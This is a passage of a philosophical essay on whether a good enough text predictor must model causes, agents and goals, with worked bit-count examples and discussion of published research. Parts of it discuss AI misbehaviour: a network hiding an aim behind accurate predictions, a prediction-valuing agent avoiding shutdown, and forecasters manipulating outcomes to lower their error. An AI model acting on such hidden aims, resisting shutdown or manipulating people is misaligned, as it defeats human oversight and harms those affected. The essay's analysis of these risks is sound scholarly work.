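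Block, by contrast, cares about how a system produces its answers. Researchers can investigate this too, and experiments on Othello-GPT show that at least one predictor doesn't work like his lookup table. These experiments can't meet Searle's demand. His room already gives perfect answers, and he would deny that it understands Chinese whatever the rulebook contained, so neither a shorter code nor a better internal model could change his verdict.

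## Must a good enough predictor model causes and agents?

The planetary network learned ellipses because ellipses were enough to predict its data. Proponents of the compression thesis can answer that predicting ordinary text requires learning far more. People write it for their own purposes and about things that have happened, so a predictor that has learned spelling, grammar and style can improve only by learning about people and events.

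Sutskever gave this argument its best-known form in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text well learns a representation of the process that produced the text. In his example, the network reads a detective novel up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the murderer, and has to predict the next word. To do this reliably, it would have to follow the clues and work out who had lied and why.

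Sutskever thinks text can teach things that seem to require eyesight. Networks trained only on text can tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because what people write gradually comes to include information about colour. A person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime and so needs other sources of information, but a network can train on trillions.

### Predicting a writer

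Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. A songwriter can spend an hour on a verse, while a network has to predict each word as it comes. The results section of a paper depends on how an experiment turned out, which the researchers may not have foreseen. So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a network matches the people it learns from. Sutskever likewise told Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance.

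This refutes the idea that human text sets a ceiling, but it doesn't show that any network will exceed it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people would also gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers. A predictor with limited resources should use them where they reduce its errors most, and many human mistakes are too random to be worth modelling. Yudkowsky replied to this reader that he had only meant to answer people who believe in the ceiling. Another reader saw no reason to think that current architectures could ever predict well enough for the argument to matter.

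Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the more modest claim that language models sometimes infer what a writer believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences affect what they predict next. He illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B another, and type O everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal values at the fifth word or symbol. When he set the network's starting values to the average for type A, 89 per cent of its output matched type A.

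The network learned this because it makes the statements easier to predict. Suppose that each set contains 100 statements, that the sets don't overlap, and that authors choose at random. A predictor that ignores the author needs log₂ 200, or 7.6, bits per statement. Once it has recognised an author as type A or type B, it needs only log₂ 100, or 6.6. Recognising a type O author saves nothing, because those authors draw on all 200 statements, but they write only a third of the articles. In the other two thirds, modelling the author saves about a bit on most statements, so training strongly favours it.

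Andreas also cites evidence from models trained on real text. A 2017 network trained to predict 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that indicated whether a review was favourable. The neuron matched reviewers' ratings 92 per cent of the time, although the ratings were not in the training data, and fixing its value made the network write praise or complaints. On a test of common misconceptions, a language model answered about 38 per cent of questions truthfully. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

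These are good examples of prediction leading to models of people. Andreas cautions that they cover narrow aspects of belief and desire, and that the encyclopedia network as a whole is not an agent, since its beliefs change from one article to the next. He also thought reliable agents would need mechanisms for planning and long-term memory that the models of 2022 lacked.

### The murderer's name in bits

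The detective novel gives a much weaker incentive than the encyclopedia. If the novel has 600,000 characters and a good predictor needs 0.8 bits for each, the total is 480,000 bits. With ten equally likely suspects, solving the case can save at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, which is about seven millionths of the total. Improving the average from 0.8 to 0.79999 bits per character would save nearly twice as much. Training on more detective novels doesn't change the proportion.

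A predictor can also save some of the 3.3 bits without solving the crime. Queloz and Beckmann observe that guessing "the butler" will not work, but crime writers have habits, such as choosing a character whom readers are unlikely to suspect. If knowing these habits raises the probability of the right name from 0.1 to 0.4, it saves 2 bits and leaves only 1.3 bits to be saved by detective work.

Sutskever could reply that following the plot helps on every page, because it indicates who would say a given line or who could be in the library at midnight. If it saved ten bits on each of 300 pages, it would save 3,000 bits, or 0.6 per cent of the code. Training also adjusts the network to its errors on all words at once, rather than making the largest savings first, and a name that the network predicts badly produces a large correction.

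So the argument is sound in the limit. But before that point, the incentive to follow clues is weak, and how soon a real network learns to do so depends on its design and training as well as on the loss.

### Two machines with the same record

A stronger incentive would not help if the data don't contain the answer. Suppose a machine has a lamp and a motor. Each is on half the time, and they agree in 90 per cent of observations. In one design, the lamp controls the motor through a light-sensitive switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten. In another, the motor controls the lamp, which is an indicator with the same error rate. Under both designs, the lamp and motor are both on 45 per cent of the time and both off 45 per cent of the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs 5 per cent of the time.

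Now suppose someone forces the lamp on by hand. If the lamp drives the motor, the motor runs with probability 0.9. If the lamp is only an indicator, the motor still runs with probability 0.5.

| Design | Chance that the motor runs when the lamp happens to be on | Chance that it runs after someone forces the lamp on | Bits per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp drives motor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.47 |
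| Motor drives lamp | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.47 |

The two designs give equal code lengths for a record of any length. The minimum description length rule can't distinguish them either, because stating each design takes the same two numbers, 0.5 and 0.9. Even with the Solomonoff mixture, which would soon predict further observations as well as anyone could, the record provides no evidence of what happens when someone touches the lamp.

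The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem for structural causal models, in which a rule sets the value of each variable from its causes and from hidden random factors. For almost all such models, knowledge at one level does not determine every answer at the next. Someone who knew the exact probability of every possible observation still could not answer some questions about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem in which the exceptions form a "meager" set, a mathematical term for negligibly small.

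Under the theorem, observations can still teach us something about causes, but they almost never settle every causal question without further assumptions. Some assumptions are reasonable. For example, if causes come before effects and the lamp always lights before the motor starts, the motor can't be driving the lamp. But a hidden timer might be switching on the lamp and then the motor, in which case forcing the lamp on would still have no effect on the motor.

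### Text that records experiments

What people write is more informative than a log of the lamp and the motor because it includes reports of experiments, such as "I switched the lamp on by hand, but the motor didn't start." A system needs the right causal model to predict such reports well. If the lamp is only an indicator, a predictor that gives the motor a 0.9 chance of starting when someone switches the lamp on by hand needs an average of 1.74 bits per result, while a predictor with the right model needs 1 bit.

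Pearl had argued that systems trained only to fit data are confined to the first level. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", since someone who only reads a scientific paper still learns the results of experiments. They then tested whether a system that learns only from records of other people's experiments can carry out new ones.

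Researchers trained a transformer to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five variables, A to E. The systems differed in which variables affected which, how strongly, and with how much noise. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

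In the main test, the network had to act for itself in systems where D was the most important influence on E. It earned close to the best possible reward, so it had discovered a causal link it had never seen in training by running its own experiments. Its choices also matched the best ones more closely than any of four simpler rules did. One of these rules repeated whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of the target, and two others relied on correlations. But the network had to intervene during the test, because observing the system was not enough.

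Another experiment had ten variables and a signal that showed which five mattered. The network learned to test exactly those five, including in combinations that had not occurred in its training.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a language model, Chinchilla 70B, a game in which one property of objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determines the reward. Delétang and colleagues used the same base model as a compressor. The player changes some objects to find out which property matters, then picks an object that is unique in that property. The researchers gave the model four example games, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. It could then play a game in which the third property did, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two properties, which may have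 helped.

Explanations can also resolve ambiguity in the rewards. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was unusual in colour, shape and texture, so nobody could tell from the rewards which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

These imitators avoided the error of treating their own actions as evidence, probably because the expert had no secret information. Everything the expert knew about a system came from experiments in the record, and the network could repeat them. By contrast, the expert who always opened the box with the prize knew something the record didn't show.

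The experiments are strong evidence against the view that training on text can teach only correlations. They also show that somebody had to perform the experiments that the network learned from, and that the network had to perform its own to learn about a new system. The causal patterns were small and had no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general.

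### Text as an unreliable sample

Even if text is a projection of the world, it may be a distorted one, because people write more about some things than others. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models have learned how common various traits and behaviours are in the United States. They built 169 tasks from ten public datasets on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. One task concerns how marijuana use varies with age. The researchers either asked the model whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana and recorded its probabilities for "yes" and "no", or asked it for the probability directly.

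A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data, and 0 meant they were no better than a crude guess, such as giving every answer the same probability. The best models averaged 22 with the first method and 41 with the second on tasks with one known characteristic, such as age, and 17 and 33 on tasks with two to five.

Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score a model would get on 63 of the harder tasks by always answering with the average for the whole population. That score was 46, and they note that treating it as the zero point would bring every model's score close to 0, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models. Giving GPT-4.1 web access did not help on 11 tasks where it had scored 0.

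Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models' causal knowledge must also be limited, because causal inference often starts from observational knowledge. Their argument shows only that the models' conclusions about interventions are not guaranteed to be correct. A doctor can know that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how many people have high blood pressure.

The models may still predict text well despite their low scores, because a perfect predictor of text would reproduce the frequencies in what people write, which may differ from those in a national survey. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the results count against assuming that a good predictor of text is automatically a good predictor of the world the text describes.

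### From acting well to having a model

Some theorems go in the other direction, from acting well to having a model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose decision has no effect on its surroundings, such as a doctor who estimates patients' risks. The surroundings may change, for example if the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The agent learns what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt assume that some changes alter which decision is best. They prove that if the agent always makes the best decision after any such change to any variable, its decisions almost always reveal the full causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they reveal an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

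The lamp and the motor illustrate the proof. Someone bets on whether the motor is running, knowing that an engineer has either forced the motor off, with probability q, or forced the lamp on. If the lamp drives the motor, the motor runs with probability 0.9 · (1 − q), so the best bet switches from "running" to "not running" when q passes 4/9. If the lamp is only an indicator, the probability is 0.5 · (1 − q), and the best bet is "not running" as soon as q is above zero. An outsider can therefore tell which design the bettor has in mind from the value of q at which the bets change.

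Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its rules don't change. The agent receives goals with up to n stages and achieves each with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

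√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its action which one is more likely to succeed. With an agent for which n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this estimates the probability of an event to within 0.075 when the true probability is 0.5. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

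This result requires goals with more than one stage. An agent that only needs the right outcome at the next step can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The agent must also handle many different goals, so AIQI, which predicts only its own returns from a single reward, is not a counterexample. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would contain a world model in the same sense.

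These theorems support the claim that prediction is necessary for intelligence, at least for agents that can deal with many goals or changes. They don't establish that it is sufficient, because they start from an agent that already acts well and show what it must have learned. A proof of sufficiency would have to show the converse, that anything that predicts well has the right model and can use it to act. Richens and Everitt prove that a correct causal model contains enough information to find good decisions for any given goal, but someone still has to supply the goal and compute the decisions.

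They also warn that no system can learn the causal model if its training data don't determine it. Their theorem covers some prediction tasks, such as classifying images or diagnosing patients, but only if the predictor stays accurate after every change to the process that produces the data. A short code for a fixed corpus doesn't meet that condition, because the two designs for the lamp and motor give equally short codes until someone forces the lamp on.

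## Would a perfect predictor want anything?

A system that predicts people well has to model what they want, but it doesn't have to want the same things. Suppose a grandmaster plays to win at her club and to lose against her six-year-old son. A network that can tell which game it is reading gives a probability of 0.9 to her strongest move at the club and 0.9 to a blunder at home. The loss is 0.15 bits when either prediction is right, so training gives the network no preference between winning and losing. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about language models, makes the similar point that being able to predict the conversation in a bar doesn't make anyone drunk.

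### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that a system without goals isn't intelligent, however well it predicts. He relies on the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton answered. "It doesn't change the world." The next token in a text is the same whatever the model predicts, so the model has no outcome to bring about.

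Sutton adds that without a goal, nothing makes one answer better than another. In chess, a good move is one that helps win the game, but a model trained on text has no such standard for what it says in a conversation. He concludes that what it has learned can't even serve as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about a truth that experience can check.

This second argument goes too far. The next word of a text is a fact, and the model can get it wrong. If the text is a conversation, the model also learns to predict each speaker's replies. Sutton denies that language models make such predictions in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected reply doesn't change them. Patel objected that models do change their approach in the middle of a problem. In any case, learning from surprises is different from having a goal. The Solomonoff mixture revises its weights after every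 symbol but has no goal.

The first argument is sound, since the training loss doesn't specify a state of the world to aim for, but it applies only to base models. Reward training gives a model something to achieve, and Sutton accepted that a mathematical system can have the goal of finding a proof. Prediction also has a large part in his own design for an agent, and a proponent of compression could accept nearly all of that design. The agent has a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of what follows from each action. It learns that model from everything it senses, and reward is only "a small, crucial part" of the model.

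### Characters with goals

The pseudonymous researcher Janus also denies that base models have the goals of an agent, but thinks that predictive training could lead to general intelligence. *Simulators* (Janus, 2022) compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern animals and rocks without sharing any animal's aims. On this account, the model is a simulator, and goals belong to the characters it portrays. The model can continue a story whose characters have opposite aims. It will also write an ambitious villain's downfall, because such stories usually end that way. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" states that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own capability.

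Janus cites a remark by Gwern Branwen that people who use language models for long enough begin to see an agent that cares only about playing roles. But an agent that valued accurate prediction should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this, because the text exists before training begins and the network never generates output whose consequences affect its loss.

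Sutton's test for whether a system has a goal supports Janus here. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, he proposed that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of the system that way. That could be true even of a thermostat. It is useful to think of a simulated chess player as wanting to win, but thinking of the base model as wanting accuracy would lead us to predict behaviour that its training gives us no reason to expect.

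However, Janus assumes that training has produced a network that does only what the loss rewards. The loss depends only on a network's predictions, not on its reasons for making them. If predicting well served a network's hidden aim, that network could predict the training text just as well as one without such an aim, and give it the same code length. So although a perfect predictor doesn't have to want anything, we couldn't conclude from its predictions that it wants nothing.

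### A bacterium that predicts its own actions

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, thinks that prediction, "interpreted broadly", may explain life as well as intelligence. In the preface to *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". Unlike Sutton, he thinks large language models are truly intelligent.

His simplest example is a bacterium. *Survival*, the book's second chapter, explains how bacteria find food although they are too small to sense which direction it lies. A bacterium can only swim forward or tumble into a new, random direction. It estimates the concentration of food from how often food molecules have recently reached its receptors, and this estimate is also a prediction of how soon the next molecule will arrive. It tumbles more often when the concentration falls, so on average it drifts towards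 food.

According to a 2025 summary of *What Is Intelligence?* on the blog Lessonist, the bacterium's entire model of the world is one joint distribution, P(X, H, O), over its inputs X, internal state H and actions O. Because the model includes actions, it covers what might happen if the bacterium runs or tumbles. Once the model shapes the bacterium's actions, and these shape its future, the bacterium has the goal of staying alive.

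Accuracy alone can't produce this goal. A second bacterium that tumbled more often when food was increasing could predict its own tumbles just as well as the first, but it would drift away from food and starve. Natural selection supplies the preference for food, much as AIXI receives its reward as a separate input. Agüera y Arcas can reply that his definition already includes influencing the future, and that a predictor has to survive to go on predicting. That reply is consistent, but it makes survival part of what "prediction" means. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which he wrote with Hutter and others, also adds something to prediction, since its self-predicting agents still learn how to behave by planning or by training a policy on their predictions.

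### The dark room

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats preferences as predictions. An organism tries to minimise surprise, which is the code length of whatever it senses. It can do this by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true, as when a person who feels cold predicts being warm and puts on a coat.

Critics object that a creature that only avoids surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises this objection and concludes that "There's more to life than that," as quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on active inference.

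Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's own model of the world. As *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains, evolution and experience give agents prior beliefs, including an aversion to dehydration. Given those beliefs, most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not be surprised.

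Suppose a creature finds food on 80 per cent of days if it goes out, and never finds any in the room. Its average surprise about food depends on what it predicts:

| Prediction | Bits per day outside | Bits per day in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Food on 95% of days, whatever happens | 0.92 | 4.32 |
| Food on 5% of days, whatever happens | 3.47 | 0.07 |
| The true frequency, learned from experience | 0.72 | 0 |

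Friston and his colleagues would reply that a creature that always expects food minimises its surprise by leaving the room. One that always expects hunger stays in and starves. But a creature that learns how often it actually finds food predicts best in both places, and it should stay in the room too. The reply therefore works only if the creature keeps expecting food however often it goes without. Such an expectation is hard to distinguish from a desire, because no evidence can change it and it makes the creature act until it comes true.

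Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that the reply only renames preferences as predictions. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, unintentionally show how easy the renaming is. They argue that AIXI's rule for choosing actions is equivalent to active inference, and begin by turning action-values into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)) / Σ e^(Q(a′))

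In the two-step lever game, pulling R first is worth 3 to the player and pulling L first is worth 2, so the formula "predicts" R with probability 0.73. The machine's owner wants to pay out as little as possible, so for the owner R is worth −3 and L is worth −1, and the formula predicts L with probability 0.88. In both cases the most probable action is also the most valuable one, but calculating either probability requires knowing what the person wants.

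Defenders can answer that the built-in expectations aren't arbitrary. *ACI 9 What is Intelligence*, a forum post, suggests that we predict that leaving the room is right because our evolutionary history contains countless examples of escape, while the animals that starved inside left no record. This explains where the expectation comes from, but the animals that stayed died of hunger, not of inaccurate prediction. The theory may still be useful for describing curiosity and preference in the same units, but its mathematics keeps them separate. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that the best an agent without preferences can do is fit its model to the world, whereas the optimum for an agent with preferences also depends on which outcomes it values.

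### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor whose output affects what it predicts can reduce its errors by changing the world. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about such a machine, which might favour self-fulfilling predictions. The usual theory of forecasting excludes such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event. Under that assumption, reporting the true probabilities gives the shortest expected code.

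Now suppose a machine publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors react to the forecast, so that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 0.5, and encoding the outcome then takes 1 bit on average. If the machine publishes 0.96 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.87, and the average falls to 0.66 bits. Publishing 0.04 gives the same average, because the bank then survives with probability 0.87. So a machine that chose its forecasts to minimise code length would exaggerate, and it would have no preference between making the bank likely to fail and making it likely to survive.

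Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast that remains correct after publication a fixed point. They prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. With more than two outcomes this is impossible. In their simulations, the prediction error was often greater than 5 to 10 per cent. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also shows that the standard rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't. Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the depositors withdrawing their money or leaving it in, so that the forecaster can't gain by changing the response.

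Whether a predictor would exploit its influence depends on how it makes its forecasts. Suppose the machine makes forecasts for many similar banks, and each year publishes the share that failed the year before. If it starts at 0.9, its next forecasts are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, and they continue towards 0.5. It ends up with an honest forecast and a loss of 1 bit. A different forecast would have reduced the loss to 0.66 bits, but the machine doesn't find it because it never compares forecasts by the scores they would earn.

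*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways in which a predictor could learn to make that comparison. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers and markets might keep whichever systems score best. A system trained only on historical data might also begin to use its influence once people act on its forecasts. Pretraining on a fixed text doesn't reward influence. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* speculates that this could change if a model's outputs affected its later training data more quickly and in more detail, because training could then favour reducing errors by acting on the world. When a process selects predictions by their consequences, low error works as a reward, and the predictor can come to behave as if it wanted a predictable world.

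### Whose goals?

McCarthy's definition doesn't specify whose goals an intelligent system has to achieve. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that they needn't be its own: "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable." AIXI is such a servant, because somebody else chooses its reward. Sutton doesn't require goals to originate in the agent either. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and could be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. He cares whether the agent changes its actions to get more reward.

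A consultant who knows the rules of the lever machine and doesn't care about the payments could give both the player and the owner the best advice for their opposite goals, and most people would call that intelligent. A system with no wants of its own could do her job, but it would have to compare the options as well as predict their results. A bare predictor could only predict what each sequence of pulls would pay, so the client would have to do the comparing. That is quick with two levers, but in chess it is most of the task of choosing a move. If intelligence is the capacity to serve given goals, a predictor's lack of desires doesn't count against it, but its lack of planning does.

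Another reader in the same discussion argues that minimising prediction error, without the reward, is enough to produce intelligent systems that learn powerful abstractions. Legg and Hutter would disagree, since they count knowledge as intelligence only if an agent can use it for some purpose. Sutton and this reader could agree about everything such a system had learned and would do, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.
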